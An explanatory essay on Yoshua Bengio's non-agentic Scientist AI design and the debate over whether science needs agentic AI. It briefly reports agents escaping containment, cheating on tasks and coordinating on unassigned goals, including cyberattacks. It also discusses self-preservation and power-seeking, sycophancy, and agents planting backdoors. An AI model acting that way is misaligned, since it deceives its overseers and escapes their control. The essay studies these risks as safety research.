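# What non-agentic Scientist AI could do for scientific research

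## What Scientist AI is and what it promises science

Scientist AI is a design for an artificial intelligence system that would explain observations and predict outcomes, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. Its main author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now directs research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded to build the system. Scientist AI would propose theories, state how probable each one is and suggest experiments to distinguish between them, which people would then carry out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect such a tool to help scientists "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", including in healthcare.

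Many people who work on AI for science doubt this, because the leading AI companies are mostly building agents instead, systems that take many steps by themselves towards a goal. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes "AI Scientists" that generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories, process the results and begin again. Despite the similar name, an AI Scientist does the research itself, whereas Scientist AI would only inform the people who do it. The dispute is about how much speed science would give up by limiting AI to that role.

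### The three pillars of agency

Bengio's group treats agency as a matter of degree and breaks it into three ingredients, which it calls pillars.

Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (LawZero, February 2026), compares a weighing scale, which can only display a weight, with a language model on the internet, which can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring some states of the world to others and acting on that preference. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favors winning over losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A system that had learned the results of every lung drug trial, and could reason from them to a compound nobody had tried, would be very intelligent even if it could only display a number.

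Smaller changes can make a system goal-directed than the chess example suggests. A program that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased has no preference, on this definition, if its training only fits its probabilities to the cases on record. It gains a preference if a programmer doubles the weight on one of the two classes. Similarly, a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, but developers can easily make it so by training it on human approval or by wrapping it in code that repeatedly prompts it for its next action.

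Scientist AI restricts affordances and goal-directedness for safety but leaves intelligence free to grow. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off and if it controls more resources, so even harmless goals can lead to self-preservation and power-seeking. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to become dangerous in this way, so removing any one of them should prevent most kinds of loss of control. They restrict two as insurance, because agency comes in degrees and could gradually return. Later incidents have strengthened this concern. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses a series of them from the preceding months, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, including cyberattacks.

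Restricting the system's affordances means that it can output only probabilities. Given the data and the starting assumptions, any consistent question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. A real network only approximates that probability, which leaves some room for error. To limit goal-directedness, LawZero relies mainly on a training rule called consequence invariance, which forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the system's answers.

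### One question about a lung drug

Fornasiere and colleagues would like to ask the system, among other things, whether a certain drug will effectively treat a certain lung disease. The example that follows uses this question to show what the system's parts do. Its details and figures are invented.

The world model proposes causal theories and weighs them. Given cell studies, patient records and one small earlier trial, it might propose three. The drug may block the inflammation that scars the lung. It may only widen the airways, which eases breathing but does not treat the disease. Or it may do nothing, and the patients in the earlier trial improved because many of them had stopped smoking. The model weights each theory by how well it accounts for the data and how short it is. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The resulting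 probabilities, called the posterior over theories, might be 50, 30 and 20 percent.

The Predictor is the part that returns the probability that a statement is true. A researcher enters the statement "patients who take this drug will have better lung function after a year than patients who do not". If the three theories give that statement chances of 80, 40 and 5 percent, the Predictor should return the weighted average:

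0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.53

A system that simply adopted the leading theory would have returned 80 percent instead of 53, a difference that matters to a team deciding whether to pay for a large trial. Bengio's group has this difference in mind when it says that its approach guards against overconfidence. The researcher could also compare the theories behind the number to see where their predictions differ. The inflammation theory predicts less scarring on a scan and the airway theory does not, so a scan would separate them better than another breathing test. The group wants to choose experiments this way by calculating expected information gain, or how much a result should reduce the uncertainty over theories.

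No one can list every possible theory about a lung, so in practice the Predictor would be a neural network trained to approximate the average. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call such a Predictor "honest" in the narrow sense that its answers depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and the form of the model, not on the effects those answers would have. It can still be wrong, for instance because its starting assumptions were poor or the earlier trial was too small.

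Language models also produce probabilities, but LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out that these measure how likely one string of words is to follow another, and people write many things that are false. The remedy is contextualization, which rewrites the training data to separate "X is true" from "someone said X". If the drug's manufacturer announces that the drug works, the rewritten record reads, roughly, "the manufacturer stated on this date that the drug works", which is true whether or not the drug works. The Predictor then estimates whether the drug works as an unobserved quantity, alongside other possible causes of the announcement, such as the manufacturer's interest in selling it. Only direct measurements, the results of executed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. If a thousand websites repeat the announcement, the data record that a thousand websites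 repeated it, which is perhaps very little evidence about the drug's effect on the lungs.

The Scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor that people can inspect, and it controls what the Predictor is asked and which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a listed harm. LawZero gives a toy case in which a user asks whether a procedure would yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the procedure would work and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and the Scaffold returns "noprediction". The Scaffold would presumably release the answer to the question about the lung drug.

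The names of these parts have changed with almost every paper:

| Job in the system | February 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes theories and explanations | world model | generator | Explainer |
| Returns the probability that a statement is true | inference machine | estimator | Predictor |
| Decides what to ask and what to release | no separate name | no separate name | Scaffold |

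Some tasks also moved between components when the names changed. In 2025 the world model proposed and weighed theories, and was also meant to generate artificial examples for training the inference machine. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues allowed the generator to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator judges them before they have any influence. They compare this to proof systems in mathematics, where a limited but reliable checker can use a powerful but untrusted prover. In the July version, the Explainer suggests relevant statements, the Predictor scores each one, and the final answer averages over the results. The part that generates ideas therefore no longer has to meet the same standard of neutrality, and nearly all of the burden falls on the part that scores them.

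### From oracles to LawZero

The idea of an AI that only answers questions predates deep learning's recent successes. In 2012 the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published "Thinking inside the box", on what they called oracle AI, a very capable system confined to answering questions. The same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", software that works out the options and displays them, as a map program displays a route, but leaves the user to act. The proposal drew objections almost at once.

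Earlier authors writing about oracles mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence that already existed and might already have goals. Bengio and colleagues see the main difference in Scientist AI as its training, which is meant to produce a system without goals, so that there is less to contain. They concede in the 2025 paper that it still shares one weakness with oracles. People act on answers, so even a system that only answers questions has some influence on the world.

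Bengio took up the subject in a May 2023 blog post, "AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?", which suggested limiting such systems to modeling observations and answering questions with probabilities attached. The name "AI scientist" now usually refers to agentic systems, the opposite of what he proposed. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio traces the organization to his change of direction that year. The long paper of February 2025 gave the proposal its present name and its first full plan, and LawZero followed in June 2025. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, it started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, and its backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments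 or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the largest commercial systems.

He has grown more confident since. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported on his interview with Fortune, in which he recalled being desperate three years earlier and said he was now convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals. He credited a line of theoretical work rather than a single finding. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues came out the next month. The July 2026 paper added a theorem that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm through goals of its own. LawZero's press release for that paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The theorem concerns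 safety. The Predictor's usefulness to scientists depends on a separate argument about accuracy, which holds only in the limit of ample data and computing power.

### Three uses, and what exists so far

The 2025 paper lists three uses for the system. Scientists could use it as a research tool. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. AI researchers could use it to find out whether safe superintelligent agents are possible and, if so, how to build them. Bengio and colleagues think this last job is too risky to give to ordinary agents, because an agent with its own goals might propose code with back doors that its users cannot detect.

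Although research came first in that list, the plan has always been to build the guardrail first. In 2025, the plan was to adapt existing language models into a guardrail in the short term and train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. LawZero's public statements have since come to match that order. The July 2026 release presents the system above all as a monitor for commercial AI, and says that LawZero expects it to speed up research "in addition". The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, and that one staff member said a wholly new model might come "maybe at the end". Scientific discovery remains one of LawZero's goals. It has announced a Gates Foundation grant that is partly meant to support discovery, and its standard description of itself still lists discovery before oversight.

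The wording of that description varies. In a job advertisement, LawZero aims to build "non-agentic AI", while the July release has "a safe-by-design AI" in the same place. According to the release, LawZero is now researching agentic extensions, which are more capable systems that act and have the Predictor inside them. The tool that eventually reaches laboratories may therefore be more agentic than the one Bengio's group described in 2025.

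The order of work also affects what scientists can learn from early results. A guardrail has to estimate the probability that a particular action does harm, while a research tool has to weigh rival theories in a field such as lung biology, including theories that no person has thought of. A successful guardrail would therefore be good evidence that the Predictor works, but much weaker evidence that the world model does.

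As of late 2026, no full Scientist AI exists. In February, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The July paper lists the requirements that contextualization must meet but gives no finished algorithm for it. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In late November, LawZero's *Research* page carried a single experimental paper, on ordinary language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal signals and found that the models could detect and locate the disturbance, often perfectly. This bears on whether an AI could notice that it is in training, but it does not test Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring piece from November 2026,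 LawZero is expected to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero does not yet appear to have published any measurement of how well a Predictor answers a scientific question.

People who disagree about how much Scientist AI could help science argue from principle, from experience with related tools, and from what they believe slows research down. Bengio's group argues that science does not need agency. It describes research as gaining knowledge through experiments and analyzing the results, and says AI has already helped with that without acting, most famously by predicting the shapes of proteins. Critics reply that most of the gain requires agency. Research speeds up, they say, when a system writes the code, runs the instrument and changes course when something fails, and an adviser that waits for a person at every step would lose most of that speed. Others think that experiments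 and institutions limit the pace of research with either kind of AI. A trial that follows lung patients for a year takes a year whichever kind designed it, and the regulator then reviews the results at its usual speed.

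## The proponents' case: a research cycle without an agent

The fullest argument from Bengio and colleagues that science can do without agents takes up about a page of the 2025 paper. It describes research as a cycle. Scientists start with data, form several competing theories to explain them, design an experiment to tell the theories apart, run it, and add the result to the data. Only running the experiment requires anyone to act on the world. In their view, the other steps consist of estimating probabilities, which is what Scientist AI is for.

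Bengio and colleagues think a system can design experiments by prediction alone, without being an agent. If it can predict how an experiment would turn out under each theory, a formula gives the value of running that experiment, whichever answer people might hope for. Experiment design is where an agent seems most necessary, because a chemist chooses an experiment in order to find something out, which sounds like pursuing a goal. Some earlier AI systems for discovering molecules did learn to choose experiments by reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them for results.

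### One turn of the cycle

A turn begins with the posterior over theories. For a theory T and the data D collected so far, the probability of the theory is proportional to a product:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

L(T) is the theory's length in bits when written in a fixed language. The prior halves with every extra bit. P(D | T) is the likelihood, the probability that the theory assigns to the observed data.

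A long theory can overcome the penalty by predicting well. If a theory ten bits longer than its rival gives each new result a probability of 0.9 while the rival gives 0.5, each result multiplies the longer theory's relative weight by 1.8, and it overtakes the rival after twelve results. The penalty depends heavily on the language in which theories are written, since a theory that is short in one notation may be long in another. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language important but leave it open.

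The system would then propose experiments that should distinguish between the leading theories. A second instance of Scientist AI would screen the proposals for dangerous or unethical experiments before people performed or simulated them. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the system has no desire for new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. It would therefore not start a new cycle by itself, and a person would have to ask for the next experiment.

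The July 2026 design complicates the last step of the cycle. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, observations of what the system's own outputs led to can enter the data only for a later training run. This rule would presumably cover the result of an experiment that the system had suggested, and retraining a large model after every experiment would be slow. A researcher could probably avoid the wait by stating the new result as a condition in the next question, because the Predictor estimates the probability of one statement given others.

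The proponents expect the research cycle to run faster because they think the work people do before each experiment now slows it down. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-wrote, notes that laboratories can already run thousands or even millions of experiments in parallel for some purposes, such as screening molecules. It argues that the bottleneck is the need for people to analyze the data, think of hypotheses and specify experiments by hand. The paper cites an estimate of 10^60 feasible small molecules, far more than chemists could ever consider one at a time.

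### Which experiment to run next

The calculation of expected information gain relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a result that is positive with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is zero when the result is certain and one bit when it is as uncertain as a coin toss. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy of its predicted outcome, minus the average entropy that would remain if the true theory were known:

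Gain = H(outcome) − Σ P(T | D) × H(outcome if T is true)

The subtraction removes the uncertainty that comes from noise. A fair coin toss has a very uncertain outcome, but every theory of lung disease gives heads the same probability, so the two terms cancel and the gain is zero. A good experiment has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the right theory.

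The lung drug from the earlier example had three theories, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose that the researchers can run one of two experiments. Experiment A is a breathing test that compares the drug with a placebo. Experiment B is a new scan of patients from the earlier trial, to see whether they have less scarring. The scan has no comparison group, so if the drug does nothing, the patients who stopped smoking might or might not look better anyway. These invented figures give the chance of a positive result:

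| Theory | Probability of the theory | Positive breathing test (A) | Positive scan (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug blocks inflammation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The drug only widens the airways | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The drug does nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Averaged over the theories, the breathing test has a 0.74 chance of a positive result, which has an entropy of 0.827 bits. Under any single theory its result is 90 percent predictable one way or the other, which leaves 0.469 bits. The gain is the difference:

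0.827 − 0.469 = 0.358 bits

The scan has a 0.58 chance of a positive result, with an entropy of 0.981 bits. The theories that the drug blocks inflammation and that it widens the airways would again leave 0.469 bits, but the theory that it does nothing would leave a full bit, because it makes the scan a coin toss. Weighted by the theories' probabilities, the remainder is 0.575 bits:

0.981 − 0.575 = 0.406 bits

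The scan is therefore slightly more informative, at about 0.41 bits compared with 0.36. The researchers started with 1.49 bits of uncertainty over the three theories, so the scan should remove a little more than a quarter of it.

If the scan is positive, the probabilities of the theories move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.78, 0.05 and 0.17. If it is negative, they move to about 0.12, 0.64 and 0.24, making the airway theory the most probable. The best next experiment can change too. After a positive scan, the main remaining doubt is whether the drug has any effect, so a breathing test would be expected to yield about 0.32 bits of information and another scan of the same kind only 0.18.

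The original choice can reverse if the experiments take different amounts of time. Jain and colleagues suggest dividing an experiment's information gain by its cost, which here is the time it takes. If the breathing test takes one week and the scan takes three, the test yields 0.36 bits a week and the scan about 0.14. Three breathing tests on fresh groups of patients, run over three weeks, would together yield about 0.61 bits. That is less than three times the yield of one test, because the tests partly repeat each other, but still more than the scan.

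However, no number of breathing tests can show whether the drug blocks inflammation or only widens the airways, because both theories predict the same result. A team that mainly wants to know whether the drug treats the disease itself needs to make this distinction. Jain and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the user choose which unknown quantity the experiment should inform. The breathing test yields 0.10 bits about whether the inflammation theory is true, and the scan yields 0.33. The scan now provides slightly more information per week.

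So the formula alone is not enough to choose an experiment. Someone has to say which question matters, how bad a week of delay would be and how much discomfort is acceptable for the patients. Bengio's group can easily accept this, because people are supposed to set the goals in its design. But the calculation then replaces only part of a researcher's judgment. It also gives the value of only one experiment at a time, and planning a series takes much more computation.

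### When nobody can list the experiments

Comparing two experiments takes a few lines of arithmetic. A real trial involves many choices, such as dose, patients, measurements and duration, and six choices with twenty options each make 64 million possible experiments. Calculating the information gain of each one exactly would require averaging over every theory and every possible result. Bengio and colleagues propose training two more neural networks, one to estimate the information gain of any given experiment and one to generate experiments worth running.

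The estimator learns from imaginary experiments. The system first samples a candidate experiment from a rough, exploratory version of the generator. It then samples a theory relevant to that experiment, choosing likely theories more often. Finally, it samples a result, assuming that the theory is true and the experiment has been run. Because this requires no laboratory, the system can produce as many examples as its computing power allows.

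Each imaginary experiment provides one number for training, the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the sampled result under the sampled theory, divided by the result's probability averaged over all theories. If the system samples the scan, the inflammation theory and a positive result, the number is log₂(0.9 / 0.58), or about 0.63 bits. If it had sampled the airway theory with the same positive result, the number would have been about −2.5, because the result is unlikely under that theory.

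Each of these numbers is very noisy, but their average over many samples is the expected information gain, 0.41 bits for the scan. A network that minimizes its squared error on noisy targets learns their average, so with enough training its output approaches the gain. Jain and colleagues add that the network generally won't need to be trained on the same experiment twice. If similar experiments have similar values, it can learn from one imaginary result per experiment and generalize to experiments it wasn't trained on. The estimate can only be as good as the theories and probabilities that generate all of the training examples.

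Bengio and colleagues would use a generative flow network (GFlowNet) as the generator. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step. For a molecule, it might add one fragment at a time, and for a trial, it might choose the dose, then the patients, then the measurement. The finished object receives a score, called the reward, which here would be the estimated information gain. A GFlowNet learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas an ordinary optimizer looks for the object with the highest reward.

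The training rule is fairly simple in outline. Let π(x) be the probability that the network produces experiment x, R(x) the reward and Z the network's running estimate of the sum of all rewards, which nobody could compute directly. Leaving out the complication that one object can be reached by many routes, training reduces the squared difference between two logarithms:

Loss = (log(Z × π(x)) − log R(x))²

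When this difference is zero for every experiment, π(x) equals R(x) divided by Z, as intended. If the breathing test and the scan were the only options, the network would propose the scan 53 percent of the time and the breathing test 47 percent. If the reward were gain per week, it would propose the breathing test about 73 percent of the time. Bengio and colleagues ask only that the probability rise with the gain, so a developer could make the network favor the best experiments more strongly.

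Proposing a spread of good candidates, even if the second-best experiment comes up almost half the time, protects against two problems. First, the reward is only an estimate, and an optimizer that relies on it completely may return a hundred variants of one mistake. Second, laboratories often run experiments in batches, and they learn little from a batch of near-copies.

Jain and colleagues review an early test on molecules that might block an enzyme with a role in some heart and respiratory diseases. Simulating how well one molecule binds took several minutes, so the researchers used a faster network, trained on 300,000 simulated scores, to supply the reward. The GFlowNet found many more distinct kinds of promising molecule than a reinforcement learning method and an older sampling method did. It did not always find the highest-scoring molecule, since favoring variety somewhat weakens the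 search for the single best result. The test supports the claim that a GFlowNet produces varied candidates, but it did not test the estimator, because the reward was predicted binding rather than information about theories.

Scaling up is still a problem. Jain and colleagues say that methods for Bayesian experimental design are generally hard to extend to large problems, and that a GFlowNet learns less easily when an object takes very many steps to build. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) adds that in spaces as large as those of scientific discovery, simple exploration strategies, such as occasionally taking a random step, will most likely miss some of the regions where good candidates lie. The generator then cannot propose the useful kinds of experiment it has missed, however well it ranks the others.

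### Rival theories and unwelcome answers

The proponents claim several benefits, including choosing experiments, which depends on another of them, keeping rival explanations under consideration. If a system puts all its belief in one theory, the expected information gain of every experiment is zero, because no result could change that belief. Standard training can easily produce such a system. Bengio and colleagues point out that when two explanations fit the data equally well, the usual training objectives score a network that relies entirely on one of them as highly as a network that keeps both. The Bayesian objective penalizes a network for dropping the other explanation.

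Jain and colleagues give a simple case in which two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose that lung patients with more of a certain protein in their blood also have more scarring. The protein may cause the scarring, or the scarring may release the protein. Anyone developing a drug against the protein needs to know which is true, but more observations of the same kind generally can't settle it. A method that returns a single causal model has to pick a direction arbitrarily. With a posterior over causal models, a researcher can add up the probabilities of the models in which the protein causes scarring to see how strongly the data support that link. If the total is near 50 percent, an experiment on the protein itself is worth doing.

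In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply contextualization to published theories too, so a theory's probability depends on how well it fits direct evidence, not on how many scientists accept it. A neglected theory could therefore outrank the consensus. The system could also test every theory already written down, although finding ones that nobody has thought of is much harder.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also define the overconfidence they want to avoid. With a tolerance of 10 percent, for example, the Predictor fails on a question if it answers above 95 percent when the correct posterior is below 90 percent, or below 5 percent when the correct posterior is above 10 percent. They prove that the share of such questions shrinks towards zero with more training. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior, which is harder to establish. The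 Predictor could still give confidently wrong answers to some questions after any finite amount of training.

Proponents also claim that the Predictor would not slant its answers to please the person asking. Language models trained on human approval often tell users what they want to hear, a fault known as sycophancy. If a biologist has spent ten years on the inflammation theory, such a model might judge it more favorably than the evidence justifies. The Predictor's training does not reward approval, so it creates no comparable pressure to flatter her. Of the proponents' claims, this one probably follows most directly from the design, because it depends only on the absence of that reward.

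Even an answer that flatters no one can mislead, for instance if journals rarely publish failed trials. The 2026 design's mathematical model includes separate variables for which observations entered the dataset, so the system could in principle account for how people selected them. Doing so for the medical literature would require a good theory of which results go unpublished, which the paper does not provide.

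### Learning from less data

Bengio and colleagues also expect Scientist AI to need less real data than current AI systems. They argue that describing how the world works is much simpler than answering questions about it. In Go, their first example, the rules fit on a page of code, but playing well is so hard that even the best programs, which use large neural networks, only approximate perfect play. DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any person because it could learn from games generated with those rules. A program that only imitated experts would have been limited to the games they had played.

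Proponents argue that in physics, real data are needed only to find the right theory, and that the amount required depends on how long the theory is. The basic equations are very short, so a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them. Predicting a molecule's properties from those equations takes enormous computation, and a network that learns to approximate the answer needs a great many examples, but the equations can generate these.

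Some arithmetic shows why this could help. Picking one theory from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits of information. An experiment with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit, so the task needs at least 20 experiments, or about 50 if each is as informative as the scan of the lung patients. Both numbers are tiny compared with the datasets used to train today's language models. Bengio and colleagues note that all the world's scientific publications are also small compared with those datasets.

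AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go, but a lung researcher has to discover the rules, which is the difficult part. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind have generally been less successful when a system has to learn its model of the world. They suggest that the models may have been too simple and that the methods for drawing inferences from them are only now improving. It is also unclear how short a good theory of the lung could be. Physics may be unusual in how much follows from a few equations. A disease involving thousands of interacting genes and cells may need a long description with many numbers that have to be measured, and the saving in data would then be much smaller.

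The generated data can also be misleading. If the theory behind them is slightly wrong, a system that searches for the best option may find what the 2025 paper calls "false treasures", which exist only in the model. For example, a simulated drug may look excellent because the simulation leaves out a side effect. Averaging over many theories should reduce this risk, since a drug that looks good under only one of them will get a modest score, but it does not protect against an error that all the theories share.

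### Theories that people can read

A prediction is more useful to a scientist if it comes with a reason. The world model would express its theories as causal models in words or mathematics, in which each mechanism connects an effect to a few direct causes. Bengio and colleagues expect these models to be readable for the same reason that scientific theories are. The length penalty favors compact explanations, which usually break a problem into simple parts. A researcher could ask for more detail about any step that looked doubtful.

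Limited computing power should have the same effect. Quantum physics covers all of chemistry in principle, but nobody can use its equations directly to predict how a large molecule will behave. A system that lacks the computing power for that calculation will fit the data better with the rougher rules of chemistry, or, for a whole cell, with the concepts of biology. Its theories should therefore tend to describe the world at the levels that scientists already use. For subjects where nothing compact works, Bengio and colleagues say the theory could include a small neural network as a last resort, though this part would be no easier to read than any other neural network.

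Even with a readable theory, a particular answer may be hard to follow. The 2025 paper compares the Predictor to a physicist who knows the laws of fluids but judges by intuition how water will flow. In the 2026 design, the system can return the Explainer's statements with its answer, which provides some of the missing reasoning, like the sketch of a proof. If the Predictor gives 53 percent to the lung drug, a researcher might see that the number depends mostly on one statement about inflammation, and check that statement.

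The system's explanations help only if it uses statements in the same sense as the researcher does. Bengio and colleagues argue that a word that has to explain many kinds of evidence will tend to keep its ordinary meaning, because a private meaning would fit some of that evidence badly. They call this an assumption to test, and suggest checking whether the system answers consistently when someone paraphrases, translates or contradicts a statement. They also concede that some of what the network has learned might never appear in words. An explanation would therefore help a scientist decide what to check, but it might not fully account for how the system reached its estimate.

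### Narrow specialists and the missing speedup

Most research concerns one field at a time, so Bengio and colleagues think a specialized network may often be enough, at least for now. They point to existing systems in biology, chemistry and physics, the best known being DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Where a problem needs broader knowledge, they would first build the general Scientist AI and then distill specialists from it by training smaller models on its outputs. A distilled model for lung disease would keep some of the larger model's ability to generalize, but would contain only the relevant biology and chemistry.

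The main reason for doing this is safety. A model without knowledge of computer networks or human psychology is less able to cause harm outside its field. Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues would even consider narrow agents, such as one that operates a robotic apparatus for drug discovery, if their abilities are limited enough and a Scientist AI checks their actions. Smaller models would also be cheaper to run, which could matter to a hospital or university laboratory.

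This part of the case is in some tension with the rest. If narrow networks are enough for most research, scientists can get much of the benefit without a general Scientist AI, and may already have a good deal of it. The general system would matter most for problems that cross fields, where a system specialized in one field is most likely to miss something, such as the possibility that a heart drug might work in the lung.

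The 2025 paper's discussion of research does not specify how large the promised speedup would be or which sciences would gain most. Its argument supports the claim that researchers would spend less time analyzing data and designing experiments, and would need fewer experiments to reach an answer. Neither change would make an individual experiment faster. The time saved on developing a lung drug would depend on how researchers now spend their time and how well they already choose their experiments, and the paper offers no data on either.

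## The critics' case: research needs a system that acts

Some critics of Scientist AI say that research requires an AI system with agency. Others say only that agents would do research faster or with less computing power. People often confuse these claims. Scientist AI might work out how the lung drug acts but take three years when an agent would take one. Or it might work as fast as the agent but use ten times as much computing power. One convincing discovery by a system without agency would refute the claim that research requires it. The claims about speed and computing power are matters of degree, and only measurements can settle them.

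Most of the arguments are older than Scientist AI. Critics first made them against tool AI and oracles, and forum users later applied them to Bengio's papers, often in a few sentences. Bengio has answered some of them directly, but replies to the others have to be inferred from his group's published design.

### Choosing what to learn from

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the case at greatest length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The tool AI he describes closely resembles Scientist AI. In one of his examples, a system learns from records of which chemicals became useful drugs, then rates new chemicals, and doctors run the trials. Gwern expects agents to be better than such a system at getting things done, which few people would dispute. He also expects them to be better at learning and prediction, which matters more for science.

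Gwern argues that learning involves many choices. For example, a system that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another dog. A neural network can choose which parts of a question to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on. It can also choose its own design and run experiments in the outside world. For each kind of choice, he cites work in which networks gained from making it.

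Choosing each experiment in light of earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a drug works only above some dose between 0 and 100 milligrams, and a learner wants to locate that dose to within a tenth of a milligram. If someone else picks the doses at random, the learner needs on the order of a thousand results. If it can choose each dose after seeing the last result, it starts at 50, moves to 25 or 75, and keeps halving the range, finishing in ten tests. Gwern cites a toy problem with this pattern from a 2010 review by Settles. Real experiments are noisier, and the savings are smaller. He says gains of 50 percent or more over an even split are possible for trials that concentrate on whatever is proving hardest to estimate.

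Bengio's group can accept nearly all of this. If every threshold is equally likely, the test with the highest expected information gain is at the midpoint of the range, where the chance of success is even. The formula therefore selects the same ten doses as the agent would. Choosing the tests well reduces the number needed, and a person can give the doses.

Bengio gave a version of this reply in April 2026, when Rob Wiblin raised the objection on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that predicting well from existing data is a different problem from deciding which new data to collect, and that a good probabilistic predictor can also estimate how informative an experiment would be. But he described the system that recommends experiments as agentic and built on top of the Predictor. In the 2025 paper, his group had presented experiment design as needing no agent.

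The choices inside the network are easier to defend. Scientist AI could concentrate on the hard parts of a question, or compute for longer when it is unsure, without preferring any state of the world. Consequence invariance would rule out only training signals that depend on the effects of its answers. This reply is a reconstruction, but it follows fairly directly from the definition of goal-directedness. If it holds, Scientist AI gives something up only at the outermost level, experiments in the real world.

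Gwern also has a shorter argument, which he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can. It does better where actions help, so the best agent must equal or beat the best tool. He says this holds if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof compares the best possible system of each kind, but scientists have to use whatever training produces. Bengio believes that reinforcement learning gives systems goals that nobody chose. If he is right, telling such an agent only to answer questions would not make it an honest Predictor, because those goals could still slant its answers. The proof also leaves out the researchers. A laboratory with a good adviser can take almost any action that an agent could, only more slowly. Once the researchers are included, Gwern's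 argument supports the claim that agents are faster much more than the claim that research requires them.

### Advice that takes planning

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, answered Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores that outcome and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that no program can go through all possible actions. Even a map program searches selectively, and harder problems need a more inventive search.

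His example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can predict what a given sequence of turns will do to the cube, but finding a short solution is harder. Computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An adviser that did better than people at such a problem would have to do original research and write its own code. Similarly, a Predictor that could predict how every molecule affects the lung would still not identify which of 10^60 molecules to consider.

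Yudkowsky also doubted that the last step, explaining the answer to the user, would be simple. A planning system might report that a certain DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, and no one could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein folds as claimed. If the programmers reward the system for answers that people understand or accept, they are training it to influence people. These points make advising look close to acting, because a good adviser has to model the world, search over plans and anticipate how its user will react, and an agent needs the same abilities.

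Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about safety. He wanted to show that tool AI would need the same kind of specialist work as any other advanced AI, and he left open whether it might still be the best design. For science, his argument partly supports Bengio. If advisers and agents share most of their internal machinery, an adviser can be about as intelligent as an agent, and a laboratory that uses one only gives up having the AI carry out the research itself.

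Bengio's group could also point out that its design separates searching from judging. A GFlowNet proposes experiments according to how informative they should be, and the Predictor gives probabilities without being rewarded for persuading people. The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* contains a similar early defense of tool AI, whose author expected tools to work out the answer separately from how to present it. However, the GFlowNet searches by a method that its programmers gave it, while people had to invent a new method for the cube. A laboratory could make the cancer protein and measure how it folds, so if nobody can check the answer by reading it, checking it would take one more experiment.

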